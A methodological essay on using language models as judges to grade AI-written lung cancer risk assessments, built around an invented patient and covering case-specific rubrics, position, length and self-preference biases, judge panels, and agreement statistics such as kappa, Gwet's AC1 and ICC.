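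The tool does not quite suit Mr Hale's assessment, because it rewards commitment to the most likely diagnosis and lung cancer, at an estimated 20%, is not the most likely explanation of his nodule. This does not change the total score for the two explanations. The assessment gives at least two findings that support cancer and one, the January infection, that supports a harmless cause, which earns three points whichever diagnosis is treated as the most likely.

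A more serious limitation is that the raters didn't have the full chart. They scored whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. By that standard, "stable since 2021" earns a point as an objective finding even if it is wrong. Researchers now also use the tool to score language models' reasoning, according to *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. A high score for a model's reasoning therefore needs a separate check against the record.

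Partial credit is also hard to automate. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, trained small language models to score residents' notes at two hospitals. They had to merge the two explanation parts because the models couldn't reliably tell them apart. At the first hospital, the best model separated fully explained notes from the rest well (AUROC 0.85), but the models for the lower grades of explanation were too weak to use, so the researchers used a yes-or-no score instead. Current judges are far larger and may handle the lower grades better, but a yes-or-no criterion avoids the difficulty.

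### Criteria for one patient

A rubric can also include criteria based on the facts of the case, such as "mentions the 5 kg weight loss". The grader then doesn't need to work out what matters for this patient, because the rubric's author already has.

Shah and colleagues tested this on Hyperscribe, a system that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. For each rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, marked the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria. A language model used the rubric to score each of the two marked notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. A little over half of the rubrics passed.

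The median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had discarded the rubrics that failed to separate those two notes. A better test is whether the two clinicians' rubrics for a case put ten other notes in the same order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the rubrics agree on the order of three out of four pairs of notes.

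OpenAI's model o3 also wrote one rubric per case, at about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. On the first four versions, agreement between o3's rubrics and the clinicians' was 0.34 to 0.44, lower than the agreement among the clinicians' own rubrics. On the last three versions, it was 0.42 to 0.46, as high as or slightly higher than the 0.38 to 0.43 among the clinicians' rubrics.

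Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better rubrics from the model. That is doubtful, because o3 apparently wrote its 823 rubrics only once, while the notes changed between versions. About two-thirds of the change came from lower agreement between clinicians, which the researchers attribute to most of the notes now being good and hard to rank. The model's rubrics are cheap enough to be worth using for routine comparisons, but the study doesn't show that they can replace a clinician's. It also tested only how faithfully a note recorded a consultation, not clinical reasoning, and the company that makes Hyperscribe funded it.

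Long rubrics need a realistic pass mark. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, they met only 34% of the criteria. Their score may be low partly because the researchers had kept only cases on which language models scored 50% or less. Even so, a pass mark of 25 out of 30 would be far higher than what these physicians achieved.

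Zhang and colleagues used templates to avoid writing each patient's criteria from scratch. Three cancer specialists wrote the templates, leaving blanks for the facts of the case. For one patient, the blank after "Identify the principal positive symptoms and signs" was filled in with "a left cervical mass of 20 days' duration" (a lump in the neck). A language model helped to fill in the blanks, using only what was in the record at the time of the decision, and the specialists reviewed the results. This produced 17,688 criteria for 405 patients, or about 19 for each decision.

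Three physicians then checked the judge on 108 responses. On individual criteria, they agreed with the judge 80.1% of the time and with one another 84.0% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at about 69% in both comparisons, on criteria about the patient's current state and whether there was enough evidence for a decision. These responses covered only 12 cases, so the percentages may not hold for the whole set.

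Templates look like the best choice for risk assessments. They test the same things in every patient, as a general scale does, but also give the grader specific facts to look for. Specialists also do most of their work on the templates, which a developer can reuse for thousands of patients.

### A rubric for Mr Hale

Suppose that another system writes this assessment from the same record:

> Risk of a lung cancer diagnosis within one year: 3 out of 10 (estimated probability 4%). Summary: This 67-year-old former smoker has well-documented COPD, first diagnosed in 2016. A CT scan on 19 February 2024 showed a 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, stable since June 2021. He also took antibiotics for a chest infection in January 2024. Rationale: Considering his full clinical history, his age, smoking history and COPD all contribute to his risk. However, a solid nodule that does not grow over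 several years is unlikely to be malignant, and the recent infection could plausibly explain its appearance. Next step: Consider repeat CT, PET-CT, bronchoscopy, sputum cytology and tumour markers as clinically indicated.

The table shows the grades for it and for the original assessment, which gave a risk of 7 out of 10. The patient and the specialists' range of 10% to 40% are invented.

| Dimension | Criterion | Original | New |
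|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: record | Smoking status, diagnoses and individual test results match the record | Yes | No: he still smokes |
| Correctness: medicine | General medical claims agree with the guideline | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness: risk level | The probability is between 10% and 40% | Yes | No: 4% |
| Completeness | Mentions his smoking history and COPD | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Mentions the 5 kg weight loss | Yes | No: missing |
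| Completeness | Mentions the January infection | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Connects at least two findings to the level of risk | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Its statements are compatible with one another | Yes | No: an infection in 2024 can't explain a nodule from 2021 |
| Use of time | States that the nodule appeared after the June 2021 scan | Yes | No: "stable" |
| Use of time | Treats the February 2024 scan as the current one | Yes | Yes |
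| Actionability | Names a specific next step that the nodule justifies | Yes | No: a list of tests |
| Actionability | Gives a time limit | No | No |
| Actionability | Repeats no recent test without a reason | Yes | No: he had a CT two weeks ago |

The original meets 12 of the 13 criteria and the new assessment meets 5. The new one is longer and reads more smoothly, so a judge using only five general scales might have given the two much closer scores.

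A simple count gives the missing time limit as much weight as the false claim that the nodule is stable, even though the false claim could delay a cancer diagnosis. A developer can give the more dangerous faults a higher weight, as Shah and colleagues' clinicians did, or penalise errors more than omissions. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a criterion scores 1 if the response meets it, 0 if the content is missing and −0.5 if it is wrong, and the average becomes a score out of 100. The new assessment has one error and one success on use of time, so it scores 25. If it had left out the comparison with 2021, it would have scored 50. The extra penalty makes sense here because a clinician who reads "stable since June 2021" probably won't look for an earlier scan, but might if the assessment didn't mention one.

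## Choosing what the judge sees and how it answers

A judge could answer ten of the 13 criteria in Mr Hale's rubric without his record or a guideline, because specialists have already written the relevant facts into the criteria. If a developer can't have specialists do this for every patient, the judge has to find the facts itself, and its verdicts depend much more on how it is set up.

### What to give the judge

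Giving the judge only the assessment uses the fewest tokens and is enough to check whether a rationale contradicts itself. To check whether a nodule is really new, the judge can use the full record, but that may be very long. The median lung cancer case in Zeng and colleagues' sample had 26,400 tokens, so a judge that answers 13 criteria in separate calls, each with the whole record, processes about 343,000 tokens per assessment.

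Overlooked entries are probably a bigger problem than cost. A judge can miss an entry in the middle of a long record without its output showing the omission. If it misses the 2021 scan, for example, it will report no evidence against "stable since 2021". To find the length at which this starts, a developer can take a claim that one entry contradicts and have the judge grade it with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of the surrounding record. If the judge catches the false claim less often as the record grows, it needs a shorter input.

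An extract is shorter, and judges appear to do well with short sources. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested an AI agent called MIRA on simulated emergency patients. A language model played each patient from a short written history, and a judge checked whether the patient's answers fitted that history. On 622 pairs of questions and answers, the judge agreed with a physician about 99% of the time. But the physician had found about 99% of the answers consistent, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. We therefore can't tell from this figure how many inconsistent answers the judge would catch.

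If the extract contains only the passages that the assessment cites, the judge can't see what the system left out, and neither could the specialists who read Cedar's evidence. A keyword search can also miss relevant records. Searching Mr Hale's record for "nodule" finds the 2021 scan if the radiologist wrote "no nodule", but not if the radiologist wrote "emphysema, otherwise clear". Including every chest scan and every weight is safer.

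A reference answer makes the judge's task easier still. Another of Ferber and colleagues' judges compared each diagnosis with the one in the hospital's records, and its verdicts matched a physician's in 96.5% of 200 cases. A third judge received the relevant guideline recommendations and the list of prescribed drugs, and its verdicts matched the physician's on 94.5% of 256 points. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes judges that retrieve these recommendations automatically.

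These tasks have fairly definite answers, but a risk assessment doesn't. A specialist might give Mr Hale a probability of 15% and recommend a PET-CT scan. If the judge uses that assessment as its reference, it may mark down an equally reasonable one that gives 25% and recommends a referral. The rubric for Mr Hale's case avoids this by using required facts and a range of probabilities. The outcome could also serve as a reference, but the judge might then grade with hindsight.

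### One assessment or two at a time

Pointwise grading suits a hospital that runs one system and wants to know whether each assessment is good enough, but the grades depend on how strict the judge is. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5's odds of giving a higher rating were a third of the clinicians', while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were almost six times theirs, so the same assessment could easily pass with one judge and fail with the other.

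Pairwise grading largely removes the effect of a judge's strictness, since a strict judge is strict with both texts. It suits a developer choosing between two versions of a system, but the preferred assessment can still be bad.

Showing the judge two texts together also creates a preference for the text in one position, first or second. The judge processes both texts as one sequence, so swapping them changes its input. When the texts are about equally good, their position can decide the verdict. This bias can be measured by swapping the texts and counting how often the verdict changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts from three small models, on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

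Even the direction of a judge's position preference varies between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the first answer, which won on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model leaned toward the second. Among 329 pairs whose verdict depended on the order, it chose the second text in both orders in 273. A developer therefore can't look up a correction for a given model and has to measure the effect on risk assessments.

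The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, record a tie if the two runs pick different winners, and a win if one run picks a winner and the other is a tie. Running both orders cancels the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of judgments and can't recover a preference that position bias hid. If a judge picks the first text every time, every pair becomes a tie. Averaging the two runs, as Zeng and colleagues did, can hide this, because a judge that always picks the first text gives each system a 50% win rate, and so does a judge that consistently prefers each system in half the pairs. Reports should therefore give the share of verdicts that change with the order alongside the win rate.

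Pointwise grading has a milder version of the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria. It proposes averaging over several orders. Grading each criterion in a separate call also removes the effect of criterion order, but costs more.

### The audit across formats

Pakull and colleagues published their audit of judges on German hospital documents in November 2026. They tested six open-weight models of 24 to 235 billion parameters, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The judges used three formats: pointwise grading, pairwise grading, and looking for errors in a section of text. Clinicians had already rated all the texts.

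The agreement figures below are Gwet's coefficients, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They cover all the judges, while the last column gives the result for one well-performing judge per format.

| Format | Texts | Agreement with clinicians | If the judge replaced the clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 0.62 to 0.87 | 57.2% of ratings changed |
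| Pairwise | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | 0.20 to 0.50 | 41.7% of winners changed |
| Error detection | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 0.52 to 0.88 | 10% of serious errors missed |

The pointwise coefficient gives credit for ratings that are close but not identical, so agreement can look high even though more than half of the ratings changed. Most of these changes were in a consistent direction. The judge rated the report summaries higher than the clinicians did for accuracy and especially brevity, but lower for thoroughness. A developer who relied on the judge would worry about omissions and overlook errors and padding.

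Pairwise grading did worst, but the format may not be the cause. Each format was tested on different texts, and with only 35 pairs, the true share of changed winners could be anywhere from 27% to 58%. Swapping the order of the texts in a pair reversed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The error detector had a low miss rate but raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the clinicians was only 0.52, the lowest in that format.

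The error-detection format is the closest to the yes-or-no criteria in Mr Hale's rubric. The audit doesn't show that such criteria are better, but their failures are easier to act on because a clinician can check the flagged sentence. A score of 3 that should have been a 4 doesn't point to anything specific to check.

### Longer text

Judges also tend to favour longer text, in either format, plausibly because longer text usually covers more and a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. To separate the effect of length from that of coverage, the researchers in *The Unreliable Judges* shuffled answers so that they no longer matched their questions. Only the long answers kept their high scores. The researchers also altered the models' internal states during judging, and concluded that length was a major cause of the models' preference for AI-written text. The scores of 71 human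 experts showed no link with length.

In Williams and colleagues' study, clinicians slightly preferred longer answers. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.2 for clinicians and for GPT-5, by 2.6 for Claude and by 3.4 for Gemini. The clinicians and models all rated the same answers, so quality alone can't explain why Gemini's ratings rose so much more with length, though the longer answers may have been better.

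A developer can run the shuffling test on risk assessments by pairing Mr Hale's record with a long assessment of another patient. If the completeness score stays high, the judge is rewarding length.

A word limit on the assessments removes much of the opportunity for padding, but an assessment of a patient with six relevant illnesses may need more words than Mr Hale's. Adding a criterion against irrelevant content may not solve the problem, because four of the five judges in Williams and colleagues' study were too lenient on that criterion. Case-specific criteria look more promising. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a general-purpose study that used them and found no preference for length. If the criterion is whether the assessment mentions the 2021 scan, three extra sentences about smoking don't raise the score.

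### The judge's own family

A judge may favour its own text or text from a model in the same family. The mechanism isn't settled. Some studies suggest that judges give higher scores to text to which they assign a high probability, as they do to their own. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was more closely linked to the model's ability to recognise its own output and to length than to this probability.

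A judge that ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, because they may be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with a separate "gold" judgment of their quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other judges for the comparison. Eight recent models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The bias for an answer is

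average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model.

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, with biases ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates would have given a different impression. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges usually ranked them first too, so its bias was only +0.97.

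The judges showed this bias even though they could not see the authors' names, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. The comparison assumes that the other seven judges are closer to the truth, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared.

Pombal and colleagues avoided that assumption by using programming problems, where running the code shows which tests it fails. They measured how often a judge said that code passed a test it had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, so its bias matters less in practice than the ratio suggests, but the result shows that objective yes-or-no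 criteria don't prevent self-preference.

When grading medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. This self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault and on criteria about emergency referrals, so grades for actionability may be especially prone to it. In a separate test on simple writing instructions, self-preference was clearly stronger in pairwise than in pointwise grading.

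Using a judge from a different model family than the system that writes the assessments should reduce self-preference on average, although the bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models and the reverse in Llama 3 8B. But changing families doesn't help if judges favour AI-written text in general.

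### AI text against clinicians' text

That possibility matters if a developer wants to compare AI-written risk assessments with those of clinicians. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, studied 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Each message had a reply from the clinical team and another from a bot based on GPT-4. Three clinicians and four language models graded the replies without being told who had written them.

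The clinicians preferred the team's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's only for empathy. The judges scored the bot's replies higher on all four, even though they had access to the patients' records. GPT-4o gave the bot 17.7 points out of 20 and the team 15.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also scored the bot about two points higher, so a bias towards text from GPT models can't be the whole explanation. Length can't fully explain it either, because the replies averaged 135 and 132 words. Hao and colleagues suspect that the judges gave higher scores for a polished style typical of language models.

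These judges date from 2024. The clinicians may also have been biased. Two of them had graded earlier batches, including one that showed who wrote each answer, so they may have learned to recognise the bot. In Williams and colleagues' study, clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family.

Pakull and colleagues also report that every judge favoured AI-written text, but their results could have other explanations. When they moved the human summary from first to second place, far more verdicts switched to the AI summary than to the human one. A judge that favoured whichever text came first would do the same. The judge in their case study still chose the human summary 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the clinicians, but random mistakes alone would pull the judge's figure toward 50%.

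Ferber and colleagues checked whether the judge that graded diagnoses in the MIRA study favoured MIRA or physicians. A physician reviewed the judge's verdicts for 37 patients, who each had one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a different physician. The judge's errors didn't favour either source (P = 1.00 in McNemar's test).

This leaves the question open, because McNemar's test uses only the patients for whom the judge was right about one diagnosis and wrong about the other. The judge's overall error rate was 3.5%, so I would expect two or three errors among the 74 diagnoses. If n patients count and all the errors favour MIRA, the two-sided P value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 0.25 with three patients, and it falls below 0.05 only with six or more. The result would probably not have been significant even if every error had favoured MIRA. Ferber and colleagues note that the small number of discordant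 pairs limits the test's power. Even with no errors in MIRA's favour among 37 patients, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 8%.

Their judge also had a very different task. It compared a short diagnosis with a known answer, so style could have little effect on the grade. A rationale of several sentences, with no reference answer, is much more like the replies in Hao and colleagues' study.

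### Repeated runs and panels

Running the same judge several times reduces random variation but not systematic bias. If Gemini is lenient in one run, it will be lenient in the next two. Williams and colleagues' judges were very consistent, with a kappa of 0.90 between runs, so repetition would have added little. Other judges vary more, and a developer can measure how much by grading just 50 assessments three times.

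A panel of different models can also reduce systematic errors, provided that the models make different ones. Suppose three judges each miss a false claim with probability p = 0.2 and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel misses it with probability

3p² − 2p³ = 0.104,

about half as often as one judge. If they all miss the same claims, the panel still misses 20%.

Real judges are somewhere in between, and their errors seem to overlap considerably. Williams and colleagues' five judges agreed with one another (average kappa 0.53) much more than with the clinicians (0.22). All five gave nearly every answer a perfect score for freedom from demographic bias, where the clinicians saw problems, so voting could not have corrected this. The best panel, with weights chosen to match the clinicians, was equivalent to them on 5 of 11 criteria, compared with 4 for the best single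 judge and 1 for a panel with equal weights. Pakull and colleagues found no measurable gain from a panel of three models.

The best reason to use a panel of judges is to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. They also found less self-preference on criteria where the judges agreed. For risk assessments, it may make sense to add a second judge and have a clinician read the cases where the two disagree, though this misses errors that both make.

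### Instructions, worked examples and quotations

More detailed instructions don't reliably make a better judge. Pakull and colleagues gave their judges the definitions from the clinicians' own training manual, and in pointwise grading all six models' scores moved further from the clinicians'. They suggest that the definitions interfered with the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "thorough". In error detection, adding definitions helped four models find more errors. The definitions were for general criteria, so the result doesn't count against asking a specific question, such as whether the assessment mentions the 2021 scan.

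Worked examples show the judge a few texts with clinicians' grades. In the audit, these examples improved pairwise accuracy for all six models, by up to 14 percentage points, and improved pointwise scores for three. In error detection, they raised one model's detection rate by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. Genovese and colleagues cite a study of English record summaries in which examples made GPT-4o and other models worse. Examples are worth trying, but they should be tested on graded assessments that the judge hasn't been shown.

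Making the judge reason at length doesn't reliably improve its grading either. In the audit, the reasoning version of one large Qwen model raised fewer false alarms than the standard version. But when both had the detailed instructions, the reasoning version found only 62% of the serious errors, compared with 90% for the standard version.

A developer can also require the judge to quote its evidence before it answers. For the second assessment of Mr Hale, the result might be:

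> Criterion: States that the nodule appeared after the June 2021 scan.
> Assessment: "stable since June 2021"
> Record, June 2021: "emphysema and no nodule"
> Verdict: not met

The judge should quote the evidence before giving its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so quotations that come after the verdict can only justify it, not influence it. The judge should also be able to answer "not enough evidence", or it will have to guess when the extract lacks the relevant scan.

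Quotations make a verdict quick to check, and a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the record, but the judge may still have chosen the wrong passage. It could quote the February 2024 scan accurately, overlook the one from 2021, and accept the nodule as stable. Omissions are even harder to support with quotations, because the assessment contains nothing to quote. The judge has to find the entry in the record that the assessment should have mentioned, recognise its importance, and quote it.

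## Measuring agreement with clinicians

A quotation shows which passage the judge based its verdict on, but a clinician might have reached a different verdict from the same passage. To find out how often this happens, a developer has clinicians and the judge grade the same assessments. A poorly chosen sample or statistic can make a useless judge look good.

### Setting up the comparison

The clinicians should do the kind of work that the assessment informs. For Mr Hale, a lung specialist knows how much the 2021 scan matters, and a general practitioner knows whether the next step is usable. For example, in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), oncologists graded AI-written letters about cancer patients, and pharmacy academics graded answers to pharmacy questions. Including clinicians of varied experience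 also helps, because they represent the eventual readers better than a few experts do.

Three clinicians per assessment is a sensible minimum. If only one clinician grades an assessment and disagrees with the judge, either could be wrong, and if two clinicians disagree with each other, there is no majority. At ten minutes per assessment, three clinicians need 50 hours in total to grade 100 assessments.

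The clinicians need the rubric and the patient's record, but they shouldn't know which system wrote the assessment, how the judge scored it or what later happened to the patient. A clinician who sees that the judge gave a 2 may be more likely to give a 2, which raises agreement without making the judge better.

Before the real grading, the clinicians can grade about ten practice assessments, discuss their differences and fix any unclear wording in the rubric. The six family physicians in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, discussed unclear ratings before they began. But training doesn't remove disagreement. Cornelisse and colleagues held calibration meetings where necessary, yet pairs of their clinicians chose the same answer only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the material. When the researchers merged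 the four grades into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. Merging grades always raises agreement, but the increase also shows that many clinicians differed only in how strongly they approved or disapproved.

The sample that clinicians and the judge both grade must include enough bad assessments. In *IPF-RAG* (Zheng, Rui and colleagues, 2026), physicians and a language model graded treatment plans for lung fibrosis from 1 to 5, and most scores fell between 3 and 5, so the sample can't show whether the judge recognises a dangerous plan.

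A developer can add assessments from weaker versions of the system, or plant errors such as "stable since 2021" in good ones, although planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. A developer can also sample by the judge's own verdicts. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 assessments as unsafe. Clinicians grade all 50 and a random 100 of the other 950, without knowing which ones the judge flagged. They find 20 unsafe assessments among the flagged ones and 8 among the others. Each of those 8 represents 9.5 assessments, so the judge probably missed about 76 unsafe assessments and caught 20 of about 96, or 21%. Without this scaling, it would appear to have caught 20 of 28, or 71%.

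### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose now that clinicians and a judge grade a random sample of 100 assessments as safe or unsafe, with these results:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: unsafe | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Clinicians: safe | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of assessments that get the same grade from the judge and the clinicians, here 2 + 87 = 89%. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher, at 90%.

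Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the clinicians kept their overall rates of flagging but flagged independently. Their labels would both be "unsafe" in 0.10 × 0.05 of cases and both be "safe" in 0.90 × 0.95, so p_e is 0.86. Kappa is 0.03 / 0.14, or about 0.21. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

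On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. "Fair" overstates how well this judge performed, since it found only 2 of the 10 unsafe assessments. For a safety check, that detection rate matters most, along with the false alarms (3 of 90 safe assessments).

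The 20% is uncertain because it rests on ten assessments, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The same 20% from 50 unsafe assessments would narrow the range to between 11% and 33%. But including more unsafe assessments also changes the percentage agreement. If half of the 100 assessments were unsafe, the same judge, with the same rates of detection and false alarms, would agree with the clinicians on only 58% of them. Percentage agreement therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of unsafe assessments in the sample.

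Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. When nearly all the grades are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero. On one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.027. The low value doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because the sample had too few exceptions to show whether they would recognise one.

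Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this drop by estimating chance agreement differently. With two possible grades, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the share the judge flags and the share the clinicians flag. In the example, q is 0.075, chance agreement is 0.14 and AC1 is 0.87. The judge that never flags would score 0.89, slightly higher than the judge that finds two unsafe assessments. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for rare, dangerous faults unless the report also states how many of them the judge found.

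Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to Gwet's coefficients. For the same reason, comparing Williams and colleagues' kappas with Pakull and colleagues' Gwet coefficients doesn't show which team's judges agreed more closely with the clinicians.

### Grades, scores and rankings

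Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance).

The sums run over every pair of grades, and w is usually the squared difference between them, so a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. AC2 is Gwet's coefficient with similar weights. Cornelisse and colleagues chose it because it is less sensitive to an uneven distribution of grades. This helps when most assessments are good, but it carries the same danger as AC1.

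For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the assessments, rather than from differences between graders or random error. Of the choices between its versions, the one between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" matters most for judges. Suppose clinicians give three assessments 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9. The consistency ICC is 1, because the judge is always two points higher, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. With a pass mark of 6, the clinicians would pass one assessment and the judge two. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both ICCs, since a gap between them reveals a systematic bias.

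Geijer and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 30 varied items and three raters for an ICC. They also distinguish the reliability of a single rater from the reliability of several raters' average, which is higher. A study that reports only "ICC = 0.85" omits details the reader needs, such as which of the two it measured.

Rank correlation measures only whether two sets of scores put the assessments in the same order. Besides Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho is a common choice, and it correlates the ranks. Both are 1 in the example above, so neither shows that the judge is too lenient. They are also useful only when the assessments vary in quality. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a study of business advice, the judge and the experts both gave scores near the maximum, so there were few differences to rank.

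| What the judge returns | Suitable statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on one criterion | Cohen's kappa | Share of clinicians' flags found, and false alarms |
| A grade from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or AC2 | How often clinicians and judge used each grade |
| A total score or a probability | ICC for absolute agreement | Average difference between judge and clinicians |
| An order of assessments or systems | Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho | How far apart the items are in quality |

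### When clinicians disagree with one another

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight doctors (family physicians, internists and cardiologists) to sort 30 invented patients into three European classes of cardiovascular risk. Three other cardiologists, all experts in prevention, set the reference answers and settled their 3 initial disagreements by discussion.

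The eight doctors' weighted kappas against the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the kappa for all their ratings together was 0.52. The study tested language models as risk classifiers, not as judges, so it provides no evidence about how well a model grades an assessment. But it shows how much a judge's measured agreement could depend on the choice of clinician. A judge that reproduced the reference answers perfectly would have a kappa of 0.15 with one of these doctors and 0.93 with another.

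The risk classes follow from published rules, and for 20 of the 30 patients from a formula called SCORE2, so clinicians would probably disagree more about whether a rationale is convincing than about the risk class. When the researchers used a program to calculate SCORE2 from the risk factors each model had extracted, the models' kappas for those 20 patients rose from between 0.15 and 0.61 to between 0.85 and 0.90. If part of an assessment follows a fixed formula, a program can check it better than a judge or a clinician can.

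Disagreement among clinicians limits how often even a perfect judge can agree with them. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion has a correct answer and each clinician gets it wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of assessments. A perfect judge agrees with any one clinician on 80%, and with the majority of three on about 90%, because the majority is wrong in about 10% of cases. A perfect judge would therefore fail a 95% agreement requirement under either comparison.

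It is common but unfair to compare a judge's agreement with the majority of clinicians to the agreement between two clinicians, because the majority is a less noisy standard than one person. Under the same model, a judge that is also wrong 20% of the time agrees with the majority of three clinicians on 74% of assessments, while two clinicians agree on 68%, even though the judge is no better than any of them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* makes this kind of comparison, setting the judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts against the correlations between pairs of experts. The judge came out well ahead, but it might have done so even if it were no better than a typical expert. A fair test would compare each expert with the average of the other 15.

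Agreement between people is still the right benchmark if the two measurements are comparable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports 36 judges whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, so correlation doesn't help much in choosing one. It then compares the judges' kappas with the average kappa between people, which was 0.80.

### Single patients and whole systems

A judge can be unreliable on individual assessments and still rank systems correctly. For example, if clinicians and a judge each grade 100 assessments from three systems as pass or fail, the judge could give the wrong verdict on a random 30% of both the good and the bad ones and still rank the systems in the same order as the clinicians.

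| System | Clinicians pass | Judge passes | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 46 | 30 |

The judge ranks the systems in the same order as the clinicians, giving a system-level tau of 1. But the case-level kappa is only 0.39, and the judge passes 36 of the 120 assessments that the clinicians failed. A developer could therefore use the judge to choose system A, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether Mr Hale's assessment is safe to show to his doctor.

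Random errors cancel out over many assessments but also shrink the differences between systems. The gap between A and C falls from 40 points to 16, so the developer needs roughly six times as many assessments to detect a given difference. Errors that favour one system, such as those caused by the judge's preference for longer text, don't cancel out.

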